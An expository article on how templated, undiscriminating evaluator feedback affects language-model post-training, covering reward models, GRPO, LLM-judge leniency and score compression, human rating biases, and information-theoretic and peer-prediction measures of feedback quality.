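# Templated Evaluator Feedback as a Training Signal for Language Models

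## How a grader's verdict changes a language model

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. During post-training, developers make its answers more useful to people. Much of that work requires a grader, which is a person or another language model that assesses an answer and returns a verdict. A training algorithm then uses the verdicts to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Evaluator feedback is templated when the verdicts are nearly the same whatever the answer, typically a high mark and a few words of stock praise.

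Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. One answer says about 70 °C and explains that the air pressure there is roughly a third of its sea-level value, which lowers the boiling point. Another says 100 °C and adds some well-organized paragraphs on the water cycle. The grader marks both "clear, comprehensive and helpful, 8/10". Because the feedback is identical, a training algorithm can't use it to favor the correct answer.

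Real graders can also give nearly identical scores to answers of different quality. In *You're Hired* (2026), a paper on picking language models to work together, a model acting as interviewer scored ten candidate models one at a time. All ten got 9 or 9.5 out of 10, although their answers differed visibly in quality and the interviewer had a list of criteria to anchor its scores.

### What makes feedback templated

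Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Let Me Teach You*, define feedback, following education research, as any task-relevant information that a learner receives, from any source. They classify feedback along ten dimensions. The most relevant here is "answer coverage", or whether the feedback reflects all of the learner's answer, part of it (such as one mistake), or none of it.

Templated feedback is at the bottom of that scale. It is stock wording, or a near-constant grade, that would fit almost any response equally well. A rough test is to move the comment to a different response to the same prompt and see whether it becomes false. "Clear, comprehensive and helpful" could describe either Everest answer, whereas "Gives the sea-level boiling point" is true of only one.

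Feedback can use fixed wording without being templated. A checklist has the same items for every response, but the grader ticks different ones. The grade and the comment can also fail separately. A grader may describe an error precisely but still give the usual 8, or vary the grades but attach the same sentence to each. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasons of several model graders with those of human annotators, and reported that some 20–30% of the models' correct verdicts rested on flawed criticism.

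Templated feedback lacks discrimination, meaning that it differs little between better and worse responses. Leniency, a tendency to grade higher than the work deserves, is a separate fault. A grader who adds two points to every mark is lenient but still ranks the responses correctly, as long as the extra points don't push responses of different quality to the same maximum mark.

People also confuse templated feedback with constant, random and biased feedback. The invented marks below, for four answers to one prompt, show how these kinds of feedback differ. Answer A is the worst and D is the best. B is the longest, followed by A, D and C.

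| Grader | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Constant | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Random | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Biased towards length | 8 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Templated | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | 8 |

Constant feedback is the same for every answer. Random feedback varies, but the variation is unrelated to quality, so it tends to cancel out if enough independent graders mark the same answers. Biased feedback tracks something other than quality, in this case length, and collecting more of it only reinforces the wrong lesson.

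Templated feedback is nearly constant, but it usually varies a little, as with the 8.5 in the last row. That half mark might reflect a real merit of answer C, a whim, or the grader's preference for short answers, and we can't tell which from the marks alone.

### From verdict to weights

Whatever form the feedback takes, training makes the model, which engineers call the policy, more likely to produce some sequences of words for a given prompt and less likely to produce others. Training methods differ in how much of the grader's verdict they keep. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), arranges them on a spectrum of compression, from methods that keep a full written critique to methods that reduce a judgment to a single number.

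The simplest method is fine-tuning on approved responses. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, the grader assesses them, and the developers keep the ones that pass, for example those marked 8 or above. They then train the policy to reproduce these answers word by word, just as they would train it on answers written by people. They discard the rejected answers, so the policy learns nothing from them. The grader therefore acts only as a filter, and if it approves everything, the policy trains on all of its own answers, including both the 100 °C answer and the 70 °C one.

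#### A reward model fitted to comparisons

The classic route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, puts another model between the grader and the policy. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer, so that its numbers predict the annotators' choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the standard form, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that an annotator prefers $i$ is

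$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Answer $i$ has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal and about an 88% chance when it leads by two points. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected answer's.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert notes. Comparisons can therefore teach a reward model that one answer is better than another, but not that both are good.

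The label usually omits the strength of the preference as well. An annotator who rates two answers 5 and 2 produces the same label, chosen and rejected, as one who rates them 5 and 4. Meta included the size of the gap in training for its Llama 2 models, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Ties are harder to handle because the standard loss requires a winner. If developers force annotators to choose between answers they can't tell apart, the labels become nearly random, and the score difference that best fits random labels is zero.

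With the reward model in place, reinforcement learning begins. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights $\theta$ according to

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights so that this answer becomes more probable. $\Psi$ is a number that says how good the answer was. If it is positive, the answer becomes more probable; if negative, less. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. All of the grader's influence passes through $\Psi$.

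#### A judge's score as the reward

Developers can also skip the fitted reward model and take the reward from an LLM judge, a large language model prompted or trained to assess responses. The judge can score one response on its own (a pointwise grade) or decide which of two responses is better (a pairwise comparison). Lambert reprints a well-known pairwise prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge receives a question and two answers, with instructions to ignore their order and length. It writes a short explanation and ends with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie.

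How well a judge tells responses apart depends partly on the format of its verdict. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge gave identical pointwise scores to 67% of response pairs, but it nearly always picked a winner when it directly compared tied pairs that differed in quality. The scale also matters. *IdeaReward* (2026), a study of graders for research ideas, found that reward models that output decimals produced far fewer ties than LLM judges limited to whole numbers. *You're Hired* treated scores of 9 and 9.5 as a tie and had the interviewer score the transcripts again side by side.

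A judge that writes a critique before giving its verdict is a generative reward model. According to Lambert, such models still trail conventional reward models on benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, nonetheless describes replacing conventional reward models with generative ones for tasks whose answers no program can check. The policy acts as its own generative reward model, guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to judge and to answer.

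DeepSeek trains the specialist models in that pipeline with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that comes up constantly in work on undiscriminating graders. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and the grader gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of response $i$, which takes the place of $\Psi$ above, is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

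The reward $r_i$ is the grader's mark for this response. The algorithm first subtracts the group mean, so a response is reinforced only if it scores above the average of the responses the policy wrote for the same prompt. An 8 becomes positive in a group of 6s and negative in a group of 9s, and uniform leniency cancels out. The algorithm then divides by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the marks, so that a severe grader who uses the whole range and a cautious one who stays between 7 and 9 produce updates of similar size. It applies the resulting number equally to every word of the response, without identifying which sentences raised or lowered the mark.

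In the table above, the discriminating grader's marks of 3, 5, 7 and 9 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The policy correctly moves towards D and away from A. However, the formula scales differences between marks whether or not they are deserved. The random grader's marks have half the spread, but dividing by their standard deviation gives the same four advantages in the wrong order, so B gets 1.34 and C gets −1.34.

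With the constant grader, every numerator and the denominator are zero. This is why implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) put a small floor under the standard deviation. It is also why a constant judge score adds no ranking within a group, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proved.

#### Training on the words of a critique

All of these methods discard the grader's written feedback, except where it changed the grade. Other methods train on the text. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that users want a good answer on the first attempt, without a critic. In its first method, the policy answers a prompt, receives a critique and writes a revision, and is then trained to produce the revised answer from the original prompt alone. The method compares each revision's reward with the average reward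 of the first attempts, because revisions are often all correct and comparing them only with one another would leave no training signal.

Their other method also trains the policy to predict the critique that its answer will receive, so the policy learns from every word of the critique. For the Everest answers, it would learn to predict "clear, comprehensive and helpful" twice.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a language model without numerical rewards. The model learns to generate the response that goes with a given feedback comment, much as an image generator learns to produce the picture that goes with a caption.

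Showing a model a critique is not enough to make the critique a training signal. Song and colleagues observe that ordinary reinforcement learning over several rounds of answer and critique would remain well defined if meaningless tokens replaced the critiques, and that the policy might learn to ignore the critiques. In their experiments, this training improved the revised answers but did little to improve the first ones.

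### Four views of the problem

Researchers draw different conclusions about what happens when templated feedback is used in these training routes. Some argue that it teaches the policy little, because the algorithms learn from differences between verdicts and templated verdicts hardly differ. Others argue that it teaches the wrong thing, because training then follows the policy's existing habits and any slight preferences that remain in the grader's marks. A third group blames the output format, since the judge can tell good responses from bad but reports only a single grade, which loses that information. A fourth group argues that grades of any kind leave out what a learner most needs, and that specific written criticism can supply it.

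## How well human and model graders tell good work from bad

Measurements support the assumption, shared by all four views, that graders often fail to separate good work from bad. LLM judges tend to give marks near the top of the scale to text written by a language model, but when they grade school essays, they more often stay in the middle or mark too harshly. Among human graders, trained essay raters agree closely on how strict to be, while customers who rate freelancers in public drift towards full marks.

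### High marks for model-written answers

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models grade responses to 5,000 prompts from a public collection of preference data. Each prompt had a preferred and a rejected response, and the judges graded each response on its own, once from 1 to 5 and once from 1 to 10. The preferred responses often averaged above 8 out of 10, but the rejected ones scored nearly as high. Two judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave rejected responses an average score between 7 and 8.

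Ties are more informative than high marks, which could simply mean that most of the responses were good. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often each judge gave the preferred response a higher mark (strict agreement) and how often it gave that response at least an equal mark (lenient agreement). Subtracting strict from lenient agreement gives the share of ties, and subtracting lenient agreement from 100% gives the share of pairs that the judge put in the wrong order. The percentages for two of the judges are as follows.

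| Judge | Scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

On the five-point scale, InternLM gave both responses the same score in more than two-thirds of the pairs. The ten-point scale halved these ties, but InternLM's correct and incorrect rankings rose by almost the same amount, as they would if it were guessing. For Llama, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose by about 11 percentage points, and the share ranked incorrectly rose by 4. A finer scale therefore helps only if the judge can already tell the responses apart.

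The reference preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people, so some of the "wrong" orders may be GPT-4's mistakes. The judges were also inconsistent. Girrbach and colleagues collected ten grades for each response, and even the most consistent judges gave their most common grade only 70–80% of the time, while the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. Because preferred and rejected responses have such similar average grades, a one-point change can reverse the order of a pair.

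Mathematics offers a firmer standard, because experts can establish whether a solution is correct. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected ten solutions for each of 70 research-level problems: one by an expert and nine by models, of which four were correct and five wrong. Judges graded the solutions from 1 to 10, with instructions to give largely incorrect work a 1 or 2. The marks from two Qwen3 judges clustered near 10, a ceiling effect. Two GPT-OSS judges, open-weight models from OpenAI, used a broad part of the scale for the same solutions, so the ceiling depended on the judge as well as the task.

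Son and colleagues had each judge grade every solution 64 times and averaged the grades. A correct solution had a higher average than a wrong one about 69% of the time with the larger Qwen judge and 71% of the time with the larger GPT-OSS judge, counting ties as half. Averaging many grades can preserve a small difference that a single whole-number grade would lose. Developers who collect only one grade per response don't get that benefit.

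None of these judges did well, since guessing would score 50%. The larger GPT-OSS judge gave the expert's solution a higher mark than the average wrong solution on only about half of the problems. The experts often wrote tersely, and Son and colleagues suspect that the judges reward length and conventional formatting. The researchers also examined 112 wrong solutions that the larger GPT-OSS judge had marked above average but their own method had marked below average. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need to check the argument.

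More recent judges can be lenient too. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic and graded three models' answers. Five leading models then graded the answers against the same rubrics. Four were too generous, by 2.0% to 6.6% on average, while GPT-5.4 was about 1% too harsh. Each answer's rubric consisted largely of penalties for errors the native speakers had found in that answer. Judges that were too lenient had typically failed to confirm an error that the rubric described.

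### Judges that approve faulty feedback

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested whether models can recognize bad feedback. Fourteen models wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then classified all the comments as valid or invalid. Human experts labeled every comment from six of the models so that the models' classifications could be checked against theirs.

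Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments (the true positive rate) but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones (the true negative rate). Gemini 2.5 Pro, an exception, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but also accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges.

Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a grader that approved everything would be right about 92.5% of the time. If a grader accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones, its approval raises the probability that a comment is valid only from 92.5% to about 94%. About two-thirds of the comments it rejects are valid.

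Jain and colleagues tried two ways of correcting for lenient judges when estimating what share of each model's comments were valid. One was to change the voting rule. A simple majority of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of invalid comments. A "minority veto", which rejected any comment that at least four judges voted against, rejected 30.9% of invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of valid ones. The largest error in the estimated share fell from 17.6 percentage points with the worst single judge to 2.8 with the veto. However, Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold, and no voting rule can catch an invalid comment that every judge approves.

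Their other correction estimates how lenient each judge is. Suppose a share $g$ of a model's comments are valid, and a judge has true positive rate $v^+$ and true negative rate $v^-$. The share of comments that the judge approves should then be

$$P = g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-).$$

The first term covers valid comments that the judge accepts, and the second covers invalid ones that it accepts. Jain and colleagues knew $P$ for all 196 writer-judge pairs and used regression to find the values of $g$, $v^+$ and $v^-$ that best fitted these figures, with the human labels as an anchor.

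Without any human labels, the regression did worse than voting, with an error of 15.8 points. With labels for five models, its error on the sixth fell to 1.2 points. Comparing this with the veto's 2.8 slightly favors the regression, because the 1.2 is an average over tests on one model at a time, while the 2.8 is the worst result among six models.

The regression also corrects only the total, so developers might learn that 7% of a model's comments are bad but not which ones. Most training algorithms need a judgment of each response.

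### Middling marks and harsh judges

Other judges rarely use either end of the scale. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models grade 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, using a scale of 1 to 6. Scores of 2, 3 or 4 made up 97% of the models' marks and 85% of the human marks. The typical model gave a 5 or 6 to only 3% of the 72 essays that human raters had scored that high.

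An average can hide this compression. Kimi-K2.6's average mark differed from the human raters' by just 0.01 points, because it marked weak essays too high and strong ones too low, and the errors offset each other. Stretching the scale afterwards helped little for a single model, because whole-number marks leave few places to draw new boundaries.

The strongest proprietary models may do better than open-weight ones. Rangel and Davalos tested them on 50 essays, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.748 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large discrepancies more than small ones. Two human raters typically score 0.745 on these essays, and the best open-weight model scored 0.604 on the full set. Because the sample was so small, the uncertainty range for Fable's score is wide, from 0.588 to 0.853.

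Some apparent compression is a statistical artifact. Human marks contain errors, so the essays that one rater marks highest will include some that were marked too high. A second rater, human or model, will tend to give that group lower marks. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, allowed for this by using four sets of English-language essays that two trained people had scored independently. He grouped the essays by the first rater's mark and compared the LLM judges' marks with the second rater's. Compression clearly remained in two sets, was absent in another and was reversed in the last. The gap between 97% and 85% doesn't depend on this kind of grouping, so it is firmer evidence that the models in Rangel and Davalos's study avoided the extremes.

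Models that grade images show a similar pattern. Doctors screen for cognitive impairment by asking patients to draw a clock showing a particular time, then score the drawing from 0 to 5. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had several leading models score 597 of these drawings, about 100 at each score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5.

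GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the best drawings and to 26 of those that deserved a 4, which suggests that it had trouble telling the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model can give top marks but holds back when they are due. However, a judge that was merely reluctant to give a 5 would still give more of them to the best drawings.

Sunkavalli also had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Eleven gave lower marks than the human reference, by 23 to 189 points on average, while Llama 3.3 70B gave marks 30 points higher. Correlation with the human marks barely reflected these differences, because it ignores a constant shift. It was 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.53 for the harshest model.

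Outside education, *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence* (2026) found that a model judge was slightly harsher than human evaluators on most criteria when grading model-written reports about racial bias in criminal sentencing. For how well the reports described the limitations of their data, the model judge gave an average score of 0.75, compared with 0.94 from the human evaluators.

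The studies suggest that judges are more often lenient with model-written text and more often severe with student work. The sentencing reports are an exception. None of these studies had the same judges grade comparable work from both sources against one rubric, so differences in the tasks, scales and human standards could also explain the pattern. If the pattern is real, leniency is the more pressing problem for training, because the responses come from a language model.

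GRPO cancels out uniform harshness or leniency in grading, but compressing the scores is harmful when responses of different quality get the same whole-number mark.

### Stock praise and stock criticism

Written comments can be just as uniform as marks. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, Agostini and Picasso (2026) had seven models from 2024 comment on the work of 35 groups of trainee teachers. Each group had redesigned a lesson that had gone badly. All seven models praised all 35 pieces, but they corrected errors in only 0–14% of them, depending on the model.

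The models criticized the general approach in 74–100% of the pieces, and all but one model offered specific advice on every piece, so the figures above don't show that the models avoided criticism. Agostini and Picasso describe their request as generic, but the prompt contained a detailed rubric and asked for suggestions for improvement. Their corrections category mainly covered formal and grammatical mistakes, and they don't report how many the work contained. GPT-4o, one of the seven models studied, sorted the comments into categories, which is another reason to treat the exact percentages with caution.

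More worryingly, some of the criticism would be plausible for other lesson plans too. Mistral Large advised a group to make its learning objectives "more specific and measurable", and another model recommended digital tools to support collaborative learning. A grader can therefore be critical and still give templated feedback, so counting how often it praises or criticizes isn't enough.

Researchers receive similarly vague comments on their papers. In *GOODPOINT*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 13 authors to rate model-written feedback on their own manuscripts. On a five-point scale for specificity, comments from Qwen3-8B, a small model without special training for the task, averaged 2.89, while those from Gemini-3-flash averaged 4.42. The authors considered 41.5% of Qwen3-8B's comments valid, compared with 72.3% of Gemini's. One author complained that a comment was too vague to judge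 whether it was valid.

The small model produced about 21 comments per paper, while a human reviewer typically made fewer than six. Bland feedback was mainly a weakness of small models in this study, so a long list of comments is not a sign of careful reading.

### Human graders

In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), Edward Thorndike examined army officers' ratings of their subordinates on qualities such as intelligence, physique and leadership. The ratings for different qualities were more closely correlated than he thought plausible. He concluded that an officer's general impression of a man influenced every separate rating, a bias psychologists now call the halo effect. When a grader has a strong halo effect, scores on five criteria may provide little more information than a single overall mark.

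LLM judges show the halo effect too, though perhaps no more than people do. Sunkavalli measured how strongly a grader's marks for separate criteria moved together after accounting for essay quality, with zero meaning no halo. In one set of essays, the values were 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and the median for the LLM judges was 0.19. In another set, the values were 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters, and the judges' median was 0.37. An earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for people and models, had suggested that the models showed more halo than people, so Sunkavalli regards the question as open.

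The trained human raters agreed far more closely than the LLM judges on how strictly to mark. Two people scored each set of English essays, and their average marks differed by 0.7–1.0% of the scale. The LLM judges' averages spanned 15–33% of the scale, and all the judges were harsher than the people. The two human raters still disagreed about individual essays, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.77 between their marks.

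Human scores can also reflect something other than quality. In Rangel and Davalos's study, human scores correlated with essay length at 0.73, compared with 0.42 for the typical model's scores. A formula that used only length, calibrated on 100 human-scored essays, matched the remaining human scores better than any of the 18 uncalibrated open-weight models did. Good essays may be longer because they develop their arguments more fully. But the raters may also have used length as a shortcut, in which case some of the models' apparent errors are actually errors in the human scores.

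People give higher ratings when the ratings have consequences for the person being rated. Jawahar and Williams (1997) combined the results of many studies of workplace appraisals and found that supervisors gave higher ratings when pay or promotion depended on them than when the ratings were used for research or staff development.

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) observed the same pressure in a large online freelance marketplace. Clients' average public rating of freelancers rose for years, but their private ratings, which freelancers could not see, did not rise with it. When the platform began publishing summaries of the private ratings, those ratings began to rise too.

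People who grade language models' answers aren't under the same social pressure, because they don't know or depend on the model. They can still differ in strictness, as Abdoli and colleagues found with their Egyptian and Iraqi experts. Models scored higher on the Egyptian questions, but the team declined to conclude that the models knew more about Egypt. Only one expert graded each answer, so the study could not measure how often experts agreed.

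### Why graders fail to discriminate

The marketplace study provides the best evidence for the common explanation that people inflate ratings to avoid harming or offending someone. The public and private ratings were of the same work, and the private ratings rose only after the platform began to reveal them. This explanation doesn't easily apply to an LLM judge, which has no relationship with the author to protect. At most, it may have learned polite habits from people who had such relationships.

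A related explanation for leniency is that graders face no penalty for wrongly approving work. In Jain and colleagues' data, 92.5% of the work is valid, so a grader that approved everything would look accurate. But they did not vary the penalty for a wrong approval, so their study doesn't show that the lack of one made the judges lenient.

Low effort is a plausible cause among people, especially when they grade hundreds of responses, but none of these studies varied human graders' effort. For models, one can at least compare how much they write before giving a grade. In Son and colleagues' study, the Qwen judge with the strongest ceiling effect generated about 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per grade, while the larger GPT-OSS judge, which spread its marks out, generated about 2,900. In the essay study, output ranged from 62 to 1,862 tokens per essay, and all of the models compressed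 their marks. More reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will better distinguish good work from bad, though a proper test would vary the amount of reasoning within a single model.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that GPT-5 rarely gave extreme scores because it had never been shown a drawing that deserved one, so they added 30 examples to the prompt, five for each score. The share of top drawings that received a 5 rose from 22% to 52%, but the share of the worst drawings that received a 0 rose only from 35% to 41%. The lack of examples was therefore part of the problem.

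The researchers also tested whether medical language made the model cautious. When they removed it from the prompt, the share of top drawings that received a 5 fell to 5%, so the medical wording had been helping.

Sunkavalli found that rewording the rubric changed which judges were harshest in English but had little effect in Portuguese. Asking for scores on all the criteria in one response also contributed to the halo effect. When he asked for each score separately, the median halo among six inexpensive judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

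Models may also favor their own writing, which could explain generous marks for model-written text. Abdoli and colleagues never had a judge grade a response from a model made by the same company, yet four of their five judges were lenient. Self-preference can't explain their leniency, but a general preference for model-written text could.

The explanation that matters most for training is that developers have made the models agreeable. Post-training rewards responses that people like, and people may like encouragement. Jain and colleagues call the pattern of approvals they found an "agreeableness bias", but they did not test its cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that post-training also teaches models to avoid extreme ratings, because human annotators avoid them, but they did not test this either. Neither account explains why so many judges are harsh with students.

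Changes that developers make between model versions clearly affect how strictly the models grade. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than the original Nova Lite did. Sunkavalli could not tell whether the cause was preference training, some other part of training or the software that runs the models. None of these studies tested the effect of preference training directly by having the same model grade the same work before and after it.

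## Measuring how much information feedback carries

Studies measure how well graders tell responses apart by using tie rates, acceptance rates and correlations, which makes it hard to compare how much two graders would teach a model. Information theory provides a common unit, the bit. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

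### Entropy and mutual information

The simplest measure is entropy, the average uncertainty about what feedback a grader will give. If the grader gives feedback $f$ with probability $p(f)$, the entropy is

$$H(F) = -\sum_f p(f)\log_2 p(f).$$

If a judge gives a 4 to 90% of responses and a 5 to the rest, its grades have an entropy of 0.47 bits, compared with 2.32 bits for a judge that uses all five points of the scale equally often. Entropy limits how much information a grade can carry on average, so the first judge's grades can't convey more than 0.47 bits each about quality, however carefully it picks the responses that get a 5.

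High entropy does not guarantee informative feedback, though. A judge that picks one of the five grades uniformly at random also has 2.32 bits of entropy, but its grades carry no information about the response. Similarly, a judge that picks at random from ten equivalent compliments adds 3.3 bits of entropy per response through wording alone, without adding any information about the response.

Mutual information measures the part that matters, which is the number of bits by which the feedback reduces uncertainty about quality, $Q$:

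$$I(F;Q) = H(F) - H(F \mid Q).$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the feedback that remains for someone who already knows how good the response is. For the random judge it is still 2.32 bits, so the mutual information is zero.

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid responses and 75% of invalid ones, roughly the rates of a typical judge in Jain and colleagues' study of comments on student programs. Assume also that half of the responses are valid, which was not the case in that study. The judge then accepts 85.5% of all responses, and the entropy of its verdicts is 0.597 bits. For valid responses alone the entropy is 0.242 bits, and for invalid ones 0.811, which gives an average of 0.527. Therefore

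$$I(F;Q) = 0.597 - 0.527 = 0.070 \text{ bits}.$$

A perfect judge would convey 1 bit. Even 14 judges like this one, with independent errors, could not convey a full bit together. Real judges also share errors, as when all 14 judges in Jain and colleagues' study accepted the same invalid comments. The amount of information also depends on the mix of valid and invalid responses. If 92.5% are valid, as in their data, there are only 0.38 bits of uncertainty to remove, and the judge's verdict removes 0.025 bits.

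Mutual information measures how well a judge distinguishes good responses from bad ones, regardless of how lenient it is. A judge that gives every bad response an 8 and every good one a 9 conveys as much information as a judge that gives them a 1 and a 10. Item response theory, used in educational testing, similarly separates how hard a question is from how well it discriminates. But mutual information also doesn't depend on whether the judge favors the good responses or the bad ones. A judge that accepted every invalid response and rejected every valid one would convey a full bit, and training on its verdicts would make the policy worse.

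Pooling grades from different prompts can also mislead. Suppose that 90% of the answers to an easy prompt are good, but only 10% of the answers to a hard prompt are. The judge gives every answer to the easy prompt a 9 and every answer to the hard prompt a 6. With equal numbers of answers to each, the pooled grades carry 0.53 bits of information about quality. But GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, where these grades are constant and carry no information. For each prompt, developers therefore need to know how much information the grades carry, just as they need to know the reward variance.

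Small samples tend to inflate estimates of mutual information. In the earlier table of invented marks, the random grader gave four answers four different marks. An estimate based on those four marks alone would be 2 bits.

### Paying raters for informative reports

These calculations require someone to know which responses are good. When nobody does, a second rater's independent opinion can stand in for the truth. Economists developed this idea for product ratings. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed peer prediction, a scheme for websites to reward honest ratings that they cannot check.

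Paying raters to agree with one another doesn't ensure honest ratings. In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer has a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one, so she will say "good" if the site pays her for agreeing with that buyer.

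Miller and colleagues pay for prediction instead. From a rater's report $x$, the site calculates how likely each possible report from a second rater is. It then scores the first rater by the probability it had given to the second rater's actual report $y$:

$$S(x,y) = \ln P(y \mid x).$$

After a bad experience, a rater can expect a score of −0.69 for reporting honestly and −0.75 for reporting "good". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by lying while the others tell the truth. The site can add a constant to the scores to make the payments positive.

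Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. Suppose everyone else says "good" regardless of experience. A rater who says "good" then scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, and one who says "bad" scores ln 0.54, or −0.62, so she will say "good" whatever her experience. With the example's probabilities, honest raters would average −0.63, so universal praise scores higher than honesty even though it conveys zero bits.

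Raters could collude, so Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the second rater at random after the reports are in. They also point out that raters can't all gain if their payments have to sum to zero. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) asks respondents to predict one another's answers as well as give their own, and gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. This removes the advantage of giving the answer that everyone expects.

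Another remedy is to reward raters for the mutual information between their reports, so a rater who always gives the same report gets no reward. Raters could still coordinate on something easy to assess. If every reviewer of a paper comments only on the prose of its introduction, their reviews share plenty of information, but little of it concerns the quality of the research.

### Scoring a review by what it predicts

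Peer prediction needs the probability of one report given another. For "good" and "bad" a website can estimate it from past ratings, but no archive is large enough to do this for paragraphs of text. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, obtained the probability from a language model. Their generative peer prediction mechanism (GPPM) scores a review $x$ by how well it predicts another review $y$ of the same work:

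$$\text{GPPM}(x,y) = \log P_{\text{LLM}}(y \mid x).$$

One model rewrites both reviews in a standard form to reduce the effect of shared phrasing. Another model then computes the probability of each successive token of the second review, with the first review in its prompt. If these estimates are accurate and the other reviewer is careful and honest, a careful review scores higher than an uninformed one by at least the mutual information between the two careful reviews, minus an allowance for estimation error.

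Lu and colleagues tested GPPM on reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and of 1,000 restaurants on Yelp. Deleting every other sentence of a review, or replacing it with a review of a different paper or restaurant, lowered scores significantly. On the conference papers, GPT-4's reviews scored lower than human ones, and GPT-3.5's scored lower still. A variant that also put the paper's abstract in the prompt penalized the models' reviews more heavily, because restating the abstract no longer helped prediction.

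A GPPM score also depends on how predictable the second review is, whatever the first one says. GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information, subtracts that part. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, define it as

$$\text{GEM}(x,y) = \log P_{\text{LLM}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{LLM}}(y).$$

This is an estimate of pointwise mutual information, the information that one particular text gives about another. Averaging it over many pairs estimates the mutual information. In a word-association example from *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026), people who hear "shove" answer "push" 94% of the time, although "push" makes up only 0.05% of answers to all cues. The pair has a pointwise mutual information of log₂(0.94/0.0005), or 10.9 bits. If a cue left the probability of "push" at 0.05%, its pointwise mutual information with "push"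 would be zero.

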